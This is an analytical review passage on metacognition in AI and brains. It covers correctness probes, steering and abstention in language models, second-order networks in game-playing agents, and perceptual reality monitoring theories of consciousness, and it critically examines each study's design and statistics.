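A probe shows that an experimenter can extract information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model as soon as their probe assigned a probability of at least 85 per cent to its current answer being correct. This cut the text the model generated by about 24 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts saved a similar amount of text but gave an accuracy of about 82.5 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes whether it is right but does not use the information efficiently. In this set-up the probe's judgement determines when to stop, so the whole system uses that judgement even if the language model does not.

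*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap in multiple-choice tests, where probes trained to pick the right option from a model's hidden states were consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. But the probes learned from an answer key for each test, which the model did not have, so some of their extra accuracy may come from that training rather than from knowledge in the model.

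To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers can change it and observe the result. In activation steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If a model relies on the direction a probe finds, pushing its internal states along that direction should change its behaviour. Most such attempts with correctness probes have failed. Yuan and colleagues steered away from the "error" direction and gained at most 4 points of accuracy. Asking the model to revise answers that the probe flagged did not help, and replacing hidden states from wrong attempts with ones from right attempts often made the output incoherent. Kirin's attempts to improve answers by steering also failed, although withholding the 30 per cent of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. When Ishraq and colleagues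 pushed one model's states along the difficulty direction, their probe's predictions in later layers changed, but the length of the model's reasoning did not.

The models may still use this information despite these failures. Ishraq and colleagues tested steering at only one layer, in one direction and at one strength. A model may also spread the signal over many directions, of which the probe has found only one. Steering away from a sign of error may not be enough to correct the reasoning.

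Letting a model decline to answer is a fairer test, since confidence could affect that decision without improving the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave models 1,000 four-option questions and measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did.

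GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. It declined 56.6 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer every question.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when steered towards high confidence. This large effect is partly a result of how they chose the steering direction. They found it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only slightly, so adding the direction could reduce abstention simply by making the option to abstain less attractive. GPT-4o's first-round confidence avoids this problem because that round had no option to abstain.

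A model can use its confidence without having special knowledge of its errors. A probe on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from its output probabilities. No further information about correctness in those states helped predict when Gemma would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues therefore attribute the decision to abstain to internal confidence, not to privileged access to whether the answer is right.

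When each model was asked to rate its answer in words, the ratings predicted correctness less well than the output probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of when the model would abstain. This suggests that abstention depends on more than the strength of the preferred answer. Cencerrado and colleagues found a related pattern in models that sometimes wrote "I don't know" without being invited to. The probe gave those questions even lower scores than the ones the models answered incorrectly.

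### Judge and judged in one network

A probe is a network that researchers train separately from the language model. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can report its own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person receives a live measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it.

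The model receives sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. A program calculates each label by averaging the model's hidden states over the sentence and measuring how far the average lies along a chosen direction. The prompt does not describe the direction, so the model has to infer the pattern from the examples, without any change to its weights. In the reporting task, it then predicts the label of a new sentence.

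One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, ranked by how much of the variation between hidden states they explain. Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels better with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and did better on components that explained more variation, but it still did considerably worse than an ideal observer. Ji-An and colleagues infer that the model can monitor only a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its full range of activity.

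In the explicit control task, the model must write a sentence whose activations match a given label. With up to 256 examples, it could shift its activations along the moral direction and, to a lesser extent, along the leading components, but it had little control over the minor components.

This design differs from a correctness probe on all four of the questions from the first section:

| | Correctness probe | Activation reporting |
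|---|---|---|
| What it reads | hidden states of a frozen model | the sentences and labels, through the model's own layers |
| What it learns to predict | whether an answer is right | which side of a cut-off an activation falls on |
| Who supplies the labels | whoever holds the answer key | a program that measures the model's activations |
| What uses its output | usually only the experimenter | the model, when it writes a sentence to match a label |

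The labels in this study describe the model's internal state, so predicting them is closer to metacognition than predicting whether an answer matches an answer key. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) groups the study with experiments in which models sometimes detect a concept that researchers injected into their activations. It describes such abilities as highly dependent on context, and notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed at tasks as simple as detecting the length of its own reasoning.

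A model may not need to monitor itself to report these labels correctly, though. It could predict a label on the moral direction by judging whether the sentence describes something immoral, which is a first-order question. Success on the principal components is harder to explain this way, because most of them have little to do with morality. But each label depends only on the sentence and the model's fixed weights, so patterns in the text could be enough to predict it. The test that Ashuach and colleagues applied to correctness could be used here too. If a different model received the same sentences and labels and predicted new labels just as well, the reports would not be evidence of special access.

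Explicit control allows a similar shortcut. A model can change its activations along the moral direction by writing about a theft instead of a kindness, much as a person can slow their heart by lying down, without controlling it directly. Ji-An and colleagues therefore included a version of the task with a preset sentence, so the model cannot rely on word choice.

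## Second-order networks inside artificial agents

A second-order network can change what an agent does either by feeding its output into the agent's decisions or by reshaping the first-order network during training, when correcting errors in the judgement also adjusts the weights that produce the agent's actions. Researchers have tried both in small agents that play simple games or move around grids. The second-order networks sometimes made informative bets, but there is little good evidence that they made the agents better at their tasks.

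### The 2010 comparator with a cascade

Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues, including Pasquali and Cleeremans, built the comparator and wagering units from the 2010 simulations into game-playing agents in *MAPS* (2025). The fullest account is in Vargas Mazuera's master's thesis, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025), which lists the paper as awaiting submission to a journal. No published version seems to have appeared since.

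The new ingredient is the cascade, which builds up a unit's activation over 50 small steps instead of computing it in one. If n is the activation the unit would ordinarily have, then

a(t) = 0.02n + 0.98a(t − 1)

A unit that starts at 0 and has an n of 1 reaches 0.02 after one step, about 0.04 after two and 0.64 after fifty. Vargas Mazuera and colleagues hoped that this gradual build-up would give the second-order network more information.

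To separate the effects of the two additions, they compared six settings, starting with new versions of the blindsight and grammar tasks. The table gives the first-order network's accuracy, averaged over 450 runs per setting.

| Setting | Blindsight | Grammar, short training | Grammar, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Cascade only | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
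| Second-order network only | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Second-order network, cascade in the first network | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Second-order network, cascade in the second network | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Second-order network, cascade in both | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

In the blindsight task, the second-order network alone raised accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96, which was not statistically significant. The reported z-score of 0.77 implies that the gap was only about 0.15 percentage points before rounding. The cascade alone reached 0.97, and adding a second-order network to it made no visible difference. The strongest evidence for the second-order network comes from the grammar task after short training, where it added three points by itself, though the cascade alone added seven.

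The bets improved much more. In the blindsight task, 86 per cent of them were right with a second-order network and 50 per cent without one, where the bets presumably came from untrained wagering units. In the grammar task, the share of correct bets rose from 14 to 83 per cent after short training and from 38 to 59 per cent after long training. But there are only two possible bets, so simply reversing the bets that scored 14 and 38 per cent would have raised those scores to 86 and 62 per cent, higher than the trained second-order network's score in each condition.

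### Betting on the stimulus instead of the answer

Whether 86 per cent is a good score in the blindsight task depends on which bets count as right. In the 2010 version of the model, a high bet was right when the first-order network had located the stimulus correctly. A teaching version in *Tutorial 1* uses a different rule. Fleming, Dumas, Vargas Mazuera and colleagues created the tutorial for an online Neuromatch Academy course. Dumas also supervised the thesis.

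Their program generates patterns of 100 units. Half the patterns contain no stimulus and get the label "low". In the other half, the program picks one unit and gives it a random strength between 0 and 1. If the strength is at least 0.5, the label is "high", and otherwise it is "low". The program sets these labels before the first-order network answers.

In the clear condition the other 99 units are silent, so a stimulus of strength 0.3 should be easy to locate. If the first-order network locates it, the 2010 rule would call for a high bet, but the label is "low". If the network puts a stimulus of strength 0.8 in the wrong place, the label is still "high". The program checks whether each location is correct only to report the first-order network's accuracy.

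The correct bet for a given stimulus strength also depends on the condition. To imitate poor vision, the program multiplies all stimulus strengths by 0.3 and lowers the cut-off to 0.15. A stimulus with a strength of 0.2 after scaling therefore requires a high bet, while one with the same strength in the clear condition requires a low bet.

The training target has changed from whether the network's answer is right to whether the stimulus is strong, which is a first-order question. In the clear condition, a formula could place every bet correctly without a first-order network, by checking whether any input unit is at 0.5 or above. The change is easy to miss because strong stimuli are usually easier to locate, so bets on strength will often match bets on accuracy.

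*MAPS* may use the same rule. Its blindsight networks have the same numbers of units and the same learning rates as the teaching version. The results also fit, because always betting high under the 2010 rule would have scored about 96 per cent, the first-order networks' accuracy, and a trained network would be unlikely to score only 86 per cent.

### Monitoring in game-playing agents

The game agents use a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible action. They play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. The comparator takes the network's input, subtracts a reconstruction of it computed from the agent's hidden state, and passes the differences to two wagering units.

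No answer key exists for a move in a game, so Vargas Mazuera and colleagues compare the reward r at each step with a running average:

average(t) = 0.45r(t) + 0.55 × average(t − 1)

The right bet is high if r(t) is above the average and low otherwise. If four steps bring rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, the averages are 0, 0, 0.45 and about 0.25, and the labels are low, low, high and low. When each step earns either one point or nothing, the steps that score are labelled high and the rest low. This target needs no human labels, but it depends on the latest reward rather than the quality of the agent's decision. A good move that earns a point ten steps later gets a low label, while a poor move that happens to coincide with a point gets a high one.

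The bet also has no direct effect on play, because the agent chooses its action from the hidden state without using the wagering units. Those units can affect behaviour only through training, so removing them afterwards would leave every move unchanged.

The table gives average scores on three games from two rounds of experiments, with three runs per setting. The figures for 500,000 training steps come from *MAPS*, and those for one million come from Vargas Mazuera.

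| Setting | Seaquest, 0.5m | Seaquest, 1m | Asterix, 0.5m | Asterix, 1m | Freeway, 0.5m | Freeway, 1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 2.49 | 24.6 | 29.0 |
| Cascade only | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Second-order network only | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1.91 | 5.48 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| Second-order network, cascade in the first | 1.43 | 3.06 | 0.83 | 4.54 | 20.0 | 34.2 |
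| Second-order network, cascade in the second | 1.89 | 3.99 | 0.98 | 2.94 | 26.1 | 34.4 |
| Second-order network, cascade in both | 1.65 | 6.15 | 1.38 | 5.77 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Neither the second-order network nor the cascade helped much alone in this game, but every combination of the two had a higher average score than the plain agent in both rounds. In Asterix, where the player collects treasure and avoids enemies, the second-order network more than doubled the average score without any cascade. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, no setting was significantly better than the plain agent at the end of either round.

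Three runs are very few for conclusions like these. The Freeway agents with only a second-order network averaged 25.0 after a million steps, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Two runs at 37.5 and one at zero would give those figures. With three runs on each side, a score must reach about 2.78 to be significant in a two-sided t-test at the usual 5 per cent level, but Vargas Mazuera counts the Asterix result after a million steps as significant with a score of 2.22.

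Vargas Mazuera also reports that MAPS did better than a standard actor-critic agent in every game, on the basis of t-scores against the plain agent. These scores depend on how much the runs vary as well as on the size of the gain. In Space Invaders, the actor-critic agent averaged 59.3 points and MAPS averaged 26.8. In Breakout, the figures were 11.7 and 8.1. (In the thesis, "MAPS" means the setting with a cascade in the first network only, whereas in the earlier paper it meant a cascade in both.)

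It is also unclear why the cascade should help the game agents. The thesis's equations for these agents set the hidden layer to its ordinary value n on the first pass, instead of starting it from zero. The game image does not change between passes, so every later pass computes 0.02n + 0.98n, which is still n. Unless something random changes n from pass to pass, or the hidden state carries over from the previous image, the cascade only repeats the same calculation. Adding a cascade to the first network made training take about ten times as long, while adding the second-order network alone made it take 7 per cent longer.

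Tests with several agents in a shared world gave mixed results. In the first paper, agents with a second-order network and no cascade scored 76.5 in a game about claiming territory, while plain agents scored 63.5. In the thesis, which used shorter training, agents with the second-order network scored 54.0 and plain agents scored 57.9. Adding a cascade to the first network lowered the second-order agents' score to 48.5. The thesis reports gains in two simpler games about harvesting apples, although in one of them the cascade alone did slightly better than MAPS.

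The gains in Seaquest and Asterix, if they hold up, may have little to do with monitoring. The wagering units learn to predict rewards, and that training alone could improve the agent's hidden state. Training them on random labels, or on some other property of the game, would help separate these explanations, but none of the six settings includes such a control.

### Removing an agent's self-model

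In the lesion experiment mentioned earlier, from *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua took the opposite approach, training an agent with a second-order network and then disabling it. The agent moves around a grid, sees one of two cues through visual noise, and goes to one of two zones to report which cue it saw. On half the trials it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Otherwise, the agent declines the bet and scores zero.

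The agent stores what it has seen in a workspace of four memory slots, which the part that chooses actions reads directly. The second-order network, which Phua calls the self-model, receives 89 numbers, including the agent's recurrent state, a summary of the workspace and the scores for its possible actions. The self-model turns these into a new internal state, which is the only input to the confidence output. The training labels mark whether the agent's upcoming answer is right, so the target is properly second-order, although it depends on an answer key.

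Phua trained 20 agents from different random starts and tested each one with its self-model intact and with the self-model's state replaced by zeros.

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, confidence stayed close to 0.54 whatever the agent had seen. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight and argues that it supports the prediction that accurate confidence requires a higher-order representation.

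The wiring guarantees almost all of this result. Confidence is c = f(z), where z is the self-model's state. Replacing z with zeros on every trial gives the same confidence, f(0), every time, so the AUROC has to be 0.50. Accuracy is preserved because the actions do not depend on z. Phua also replaced z with noise or shuffled it, which again reduced the AUROC to about 0.50. This is also expected because either change removes the current trial's information from the only route to the confidence output.

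The experiment shows that the intact self-model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, since wiring alone would not produce an AUROC of 0.92. It also predicted correctness about five points better than a standard data-compression method. One could test whether a self-model is necessary by training an agent that computes its confidence directly from the workspace. If that agent also reached 0.92, the self-model would be unnecessary.

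In another test, Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model on. The AUROC fell to 0.49, compared with 0.86 for intact agents averaged the same way. The self-model still receives the recurrent state and the action scores, so the wiring does not guarantee this drop. But the agent's answers also depend on the workspace. Without it, the agent is right mostly by luck, so confidence can do little to predict which answers are right.

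The self-model had little effect on behaviour even when it worked. An agent with a constant confidence of 0.54 bets every time, and at 88.2 per cent accuracy it wins an average of 0.76 points per bet offered. The intact agent declined about 4 per cent of bets, which would have gained it only about 0.04 points per bet offered even if all of those answers were wrong.

In a further experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace of agents doing a memory task. Without a self-model, the agents' accuracy fell to 75 per cent when the noise was only about 4 per cent as large as the normal activity. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent accuracy with noise more than ten times as large. They were just as robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace, so the protection did not require the self-model to be running. It may have come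 from how these agents were trained, which included an extra loss for predicting their own correctness.

### Monitoring beside the decision or part of it

The agents in Xie (2026), *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, live on a circular track, where they look for food and avoid predators. Their hidden state has a fast, a medium and a slow layer. Xie added three self-monitoring modules:

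- A metacognition module outputs confidence, uncertainty, attention to each layer, and surprise, which is its error in predicting the agent's next hidden state.
- A self-model predicts the agent's hidden state five steps ahead.
- A "felt duration" module adjusts how heavily the agent weighs future rewards.

The prediction targets here are the agent's own later states, so nobody has to supply labels.

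In the first design, the modules sent their outputs back to the agent as extra inputs, which it could learn to use or ignore. Over 20 runs per condition, these add-on modules gave no significant benefit in any environment. After 10,000 steps in the standard world, agents with the modules ate 0.75 items of food per death, compared with 0.74 for agents without them.

Xie then examined the modules' outputs and found that, in one typical run, confidence stayed near 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and surprise did not respond even when the agent died. Shifting the confidence signal by 0.5, more than 200 times its normal variation, barely changed the agent's action probabilities. Xie's explanation is that the modules only re-encode information the agent already has, so the agent has no incentive to use them. A flaw in the training target may also have contributed, because the metacognition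 module's own loss measures only how well it predicts the next hidden state and never trains the confidence output to match the agent's success.

The second design makes the agent's decisions depend on the modules. Surprise triggers communication between the layers, the self-model's predictions go directly into the choice of action, and confidence c scales the usual incentive to explore by 1.5 − c. The multiplier falls from 1.4 at a confidence of 0.1 to 0.6 at a confidence of 0.9. If confidence stays near 0.47, the multiplier barely moves from 1.03.

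Xie tested this design in a harder world, where predators alternate between aggressive and passive phases, some food is poisonous, and the agent's observations are noisy. The table gives the results after 50,000 steps.

| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.90 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Modules built into the decision | 1.08 |
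| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

Building the self-monitoring modules into the decision improved on the add-on design by 0.62 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Compared with no self-monitoring, the gain was only 0.15 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.67). An agent with a larger hidden state and no monitoring had the highest average, although its lead was not significant either.

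Xie concludes that self-monitoring should be part of the decision pathway rather than an add-on. That is sensible if the aim is for monitoring to affect behaviour, but the results do not show that the effect is worth having. Most of the improvement over the add-on design came from feeding the self-model's predictions into the choice of action, which also doubled the number of inputs to that choice. Xie suggests replacing the predictions with random numbers to test whether the predictions themselves matter, but did not run that control.

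## What a reality monitor has to do

The second-order outputs in those agents concerned answers, rewards or the agents' own later states. A reality monitor judges where a sensory state came from, which is separate from whether the answer is right. Suppose that someone has to name the digit on a page:

| What happens | Is the answer right? | Source of the state |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees an 8 and says "8" | yes | the world |
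| The person sees an 8 and says "3" | no | the world |
| The page is blank, but the person hallucinates an 8 and says "8" | no | within |
| The person hallucinates an 8 on a page that happens to show one, and says "8" | yes | within |

Labelling the cases right or wrong groups the second with the third, and the first with the fourth. A reality monitor has to group them by the last column instead. Hakwan Lau has built a theory of consciousness, perceptual reality monitoring theory, around this judgement.

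### Why a brain would need one

Neurons that fire when a person sees a cat also fire when the person imagines or remembers one, and sometimes they fire more or less at random. The firing alone does not show which has happened. In the 2019 essay *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, Lau argues that the brain therefore needs another mechanism, a "discriminator", to work out the cause. If the discriminator judges that the activity reflects the world right now, the person consciously sees a cat.

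Lau developed the theory in a 2022 book, *In Consciousness We Trust*. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* describes its parts in more detail and gives three examples of misleading activity. Neurons that respond to faces can fire as strongly by chance as they do when a face is present. When people hold objects in memory, experimenters can decode those objects from visual areas even though nothing is on the screen. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before it appears.

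A brain could avoid part of this problem by imagining things in a separate system. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why this would be inefficient. To work out whether a couch will fit through a door, the separate system would need a copy of everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects look when they turn. Copying only the current scene would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game cannot show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system gives imagination all this knowledge, but the brain then has to tell imagination from perception.

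No single cue reliably distinguishes imagery from perception. Imagery usually has less detail, but some tasks call for detailed imagery. Deliberate control suggests that a state was generated internally, but some images arise involuntarily, and people also control their attention when they look at real things. Michel adds two more cues: how far a signal rises above the usual noise, and how predictable it is. The monitor has to weigh several cues, each of which is a matter of degree.

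### What the verdict does

On Michel's account, the discriminator outputs a pointer and a verdict. In programming, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. The verdict is about how well the information at that address reflects the world. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated".

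The pointer is a good answer to the objection that the 2007 model's second network might only re-encode the digit. A pointer to address 101 carries no information about redness, so it is much harder to interpret as another encoding of the dot.

The output goes to a general system for forming beliefs, which becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot and stays that way even when the person knows better. Lau's example is a magic show, where the audience knows that the vanished performer must be hiding somewhere, but it still looks as if he or she has disappeared. Ordinary evidence is easier to dismiss. If five friends say it is raining and one website shows no rain, most people ignore the website.

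Lau and Michel both use the theory to explain this resistance to beliefs, but the resistance is weak evidence for a discriminator. A visual system that took no input from beliefs would show the same resistance without a discriminator.

Conscious imagery is also awkward for the theory. Someone who pictures a cat usually knows that the cat is imaginary, but still experiences something. If a state became conscious only when the discriminator classified it as real, imagery would be unconscious. Michel's definition avoids this because it counts a state as conscious whenever the discriminator sends the belief system a pointer to it, and the attached verdict could presumably be "internally generated". But then a verdict of "real" only makes a state seem like perception and doesn't make it conscious.

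Michel, following Lau's book, imagines a robot with noisy colour sensors, a discriminator and a general system for forming beliefs. The robot might report that it knows there is nothing red in front of it but still has an urge to believe there is. Michel thinks this is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would look like. Lau admits that intuitions about such a robot vary, and asks what more plausible alternatives there are.

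### Learning to tell real from generated

Lau took the term "discriminator" from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images. The discriminator receives both these and real photographs, and outputs the probability D that each image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise D for photographs and lower it for generated images, while adjusting the generator so that its images get a higher D. Nobody has to label the images, because the program keeps track of where each one came from.

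Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, independently proposed that the brain works in a similar way. In his proposal, the discriminator receives both the sensory data and the causes the brain has inferred from them, so it judges the interpretation along with the input.

The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Suppose that real and generated signals are equally common, and write p(real) and p(generated) for the probability density of a given signal strength among each kind. At that strength, the discriminator's average training score is proportional to

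p(real) log D + p(generated) log(1 − D)

The score is highest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which gives

D = p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated))

(Gershman prints the formula with the generated density on top, which gives the probability that a signal is generated.)

Suppose real signals have an average strength of 2 and imagined ones an average of 1, both with a variance of 1. For a signal of strength s, the formula simplifies to D = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 1.5)).

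| Signal strength | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 3.5 | 0.88 |

A monitor that treats every signal above 1.5 as real will misclassify 31 per cent of both real and imagined signals. No other rule based on strength alone has a lower overall error rate. The best cut-off also depends on how common real signals are. If only one in ten is real, the probability that a signal of strength 2.5 is real falls from 0.73 to 0.23, and the best cut-off rises from 1.5 to 3.7.

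Gershman uses the discriminator to distinguish confidence from the sense of seeing. People in a wallpapered bathroom are sure that the wallpaper continues behind their heads, but they don't seem to see it there. They do seem to see it in detail at the edge of their vision, although their eyes pick up very little there. Gershman proposes that the brain's simulation is good enough at the edge of the visual field for the discriminator to classify it as real, but not behind the head. A fault in the generator could produce strange content, and a fault in the discriminator could lead someone to accept it as real, which might explain some delusions. Gershman calls the psychological part of the paper "rampantly speculative".

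An important difference from GANs is that a brain needs imagery that is realistic enough for planning but still recognisable as imagery. GAN training has fully succeeded when generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, at which point the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 for every image and can't be used to tell them apart.

A brain has no program keeping track of where each signal came from. It might learn what imagery is like by imagining things on purpose, then use that knowledge to recognise noise and involuntary images, but this is only a guess.

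### A separate variable for presence

Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as Inference in a Higher-Order State Space*, models how people decide whether to report seeing something at all. Sensory evidence X depends on a perceptual state W, such as a patch of stripes tilted left or right. Above W, Fleming adds a single variable A, which can be "present" or "absent". If A is "absent", W has to be empty. If A is "present", W can be any of the possible stimuli. The probability of presence takes all of them into account:

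P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × [sum over W of P(W | A) × P(X | W)]

In one of Fleming's simulations, the evidence consists of two numbers, one for each tilt. Left-tilted patches average (1.5, 0.5), right-tilted ones average (0.5, 1.5), and no patch averages (0.5, 0.5), all with a variance of 1. If presence and absence are equally likely, and so are the two tilts, the formula gives:

| Evidence | Probability that a patch is present | Probability of the likelier tilt, if one is present |
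|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| (1, −1) | 0.36 | 0.88 |

With evidence of (1, −1), the model would report no patch. If it had to guess the tilt, it would choose "left" and be right 88 per cent of the time when there was a patch. This resembles blindsight, although the model is undamaged.

Many perceptual states fall under "present" but hardly any under "absent", so deciding that something is there changes more of the model's beliefs. Fleming suggests that this could explain why brain scans show more widespread activity when people report seeing a stimulus. The variable A itself should change by a similar amount for either decision. Fleming cites an experiment by Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape was present. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons tracked the two answers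 with similar strength.

A distinguishes something from nothing, but not perception from imagery. Running the model forward with A set to "present" generates perceptual states without any input, which is one way to imagine something. A is "present" in that case too, so the model would need another variable to represent the source of those states.

### The cognitive reality monitoring network

Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, started from the different problem of how animals learn complicated tasks from few attempts. Their model brain contains many modules, each with two networks. An inverse model infers causes from sensory input, and a generative model predicts the input from those causes. The difference between the two models' results shows how well the module suits the situation. This resembles the comparator in the 2010 simulations, which also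 subtracted a reconstruction from an input.

Another network, which they place in the prefrontal cortex and call the cognitive reality monitoring network, uses these mismatches, along with errors in predicting reward, to give each module a "responsibility signal". Modules with smaller errors get larger signals, and each module's signal determines how much it contributes to perception, action and learning.

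Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, compute the responsibility signals with a softmax over the errors and scale them by learned priors. In their model, metacognition consists of these signals, so a person can be confident about several things at once. Consciousness depends on the entropy across all the signals. When entropy is low, one module or a few dominate, and the agent is conscious of their content. They cite binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people usually experience the two in alternation.

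With three modules and no priors, a standard softmax over the errors, each with a minus sign in front, gives:

| Errors of the three modules | Responsibility signals | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 3, 3 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 5.5, 8, 8 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.50 |

The last row is a problem for the model because all three modules fit the world badly, yet entropy is as low as in the first row. This happens because softmax cancels a constant added to every error. Cortese and Kawato write that a large mismatch leads to small responsibility signals and high entropy, but with a standard softmax this follows only if no module does much better than the others. Low entropy therefore indicates that one module fits much better than the others, but does not establish that the module's state came from the world.

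A monitor does not have to choose just one signal. In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters questions a policy in Fleming and Michel's proposal, where a slow process labels only one first-order representation as real. Peters argues that expectations about the environment's stability may conceal other policies. One alternative is the ideal discriminator, which gives each signal its own probability.

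### How people confuse imagery with perception

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while secretly projecting faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. One explanation is that the brain discounts any signal that matches what the person intends to imagine.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea against two others. Participants imagined a striped patch with a particular tilt while watching flickering noise, and rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a real patch with either the imagined tilt or the perpendicular one gradually appeared until it was just about visible. The experimenters then asked whether a real patch had been on the screen. They asked only once, because people who know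 that real patches may appear start looking for them.

The three models differ in how they combine the strength X of the real patch with the strength V of the imagery. Suppose that the patch matches the imagery, X is 1, V is 2, and people call anything above 2.5 real:

| Model | Signal used for the judgement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and imagery are separate | X | 1 | imagined |
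| Imagery suppresses matching perception | X − V | −1 | imagined |
| Perception and imagery mix | X + V | 3 | real |

The results supported mixing. Among the 272 participants, 41 per cent of those who saw a matching patch judged it real, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw a perpendicular one. In the matching group, people who judged the patch real also rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid (3.12 compared with 2.16).

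The gap between 41 and 25 per cent is less reliable than it seems, because the analysis excluded 36 people who reported a patch with the wrong tilt. In the perpendicular group, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so the exclusion removed people who had mistaken their imagery for a real patch. Anyone who made the same mistake in the matching group stayed in and counted as correct. If all 36 came from the perpendicular group, including them would raise its share of "real" judgements to about 42 per cent and eliminate the gap.

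A second experiment avoids this comparison because it never showed a patch. About 40 of the 339 participants reported one anyway, and their imagery on that trial was more vivid on average than the others' (2.80 against 2.29). This fits the idea that people judge reality by whether a signal's strength crosses a threshold.

The threshold may vary from person to person. In the matching group of the first experiment, people who missed the real patch had rated their imagery as more vivid on earlier trials (2.48) than people who noticed it (2.11), though the difference was only just significant. If everyone used the same threshold, vivid imagery should have made people more likely to call the patch real. The result makes more sense if people with vivid imagery set a higher threshold, as an ideal discriminator would. In the earlier example, if imagined signals averaged 1.8 instead of 1, the best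 threshold would move from 1.5 to 1.9, and the error rate would rise from 31 to 46 per cent.

Expectations could shift the threshold too. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants, who did not know about the hidden projector and rarely encountered projected pictures, had little reason to think that what they saw was real. In the formula, this is a low share of real signals, which raises the cut-off.

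Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans from 35 people. Activity in three frontal and insular regions tracked both how vivid imagery was and how visible a real stimulus was. A classifier trained to tell strong from weak experiences of one kind could also tell strong from weak experiences of the other, but with only 52 to 53 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues followed this in 2025 with an imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, published in *Neuron*. Scientific American locates the signal in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects, and the threshold in the anterior insula. If the signal were too strong or the threshold too low, a person could mistake imagination for reality. Dijkstra suggests that a badly set threshold may contribute to hallucinations in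 schizophrenia. Imaging alone can't establish that either region produces the judgement, because it records only which activity accompanies the judgement.

People can also be confident about a mistaken judgement of reality. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked whether people have insight into these mistakes, and answered in their title, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. A second-order network that reproduced human confidence perfectly might therefore still fail as a reality monitor.

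### Indicators for artificial systems

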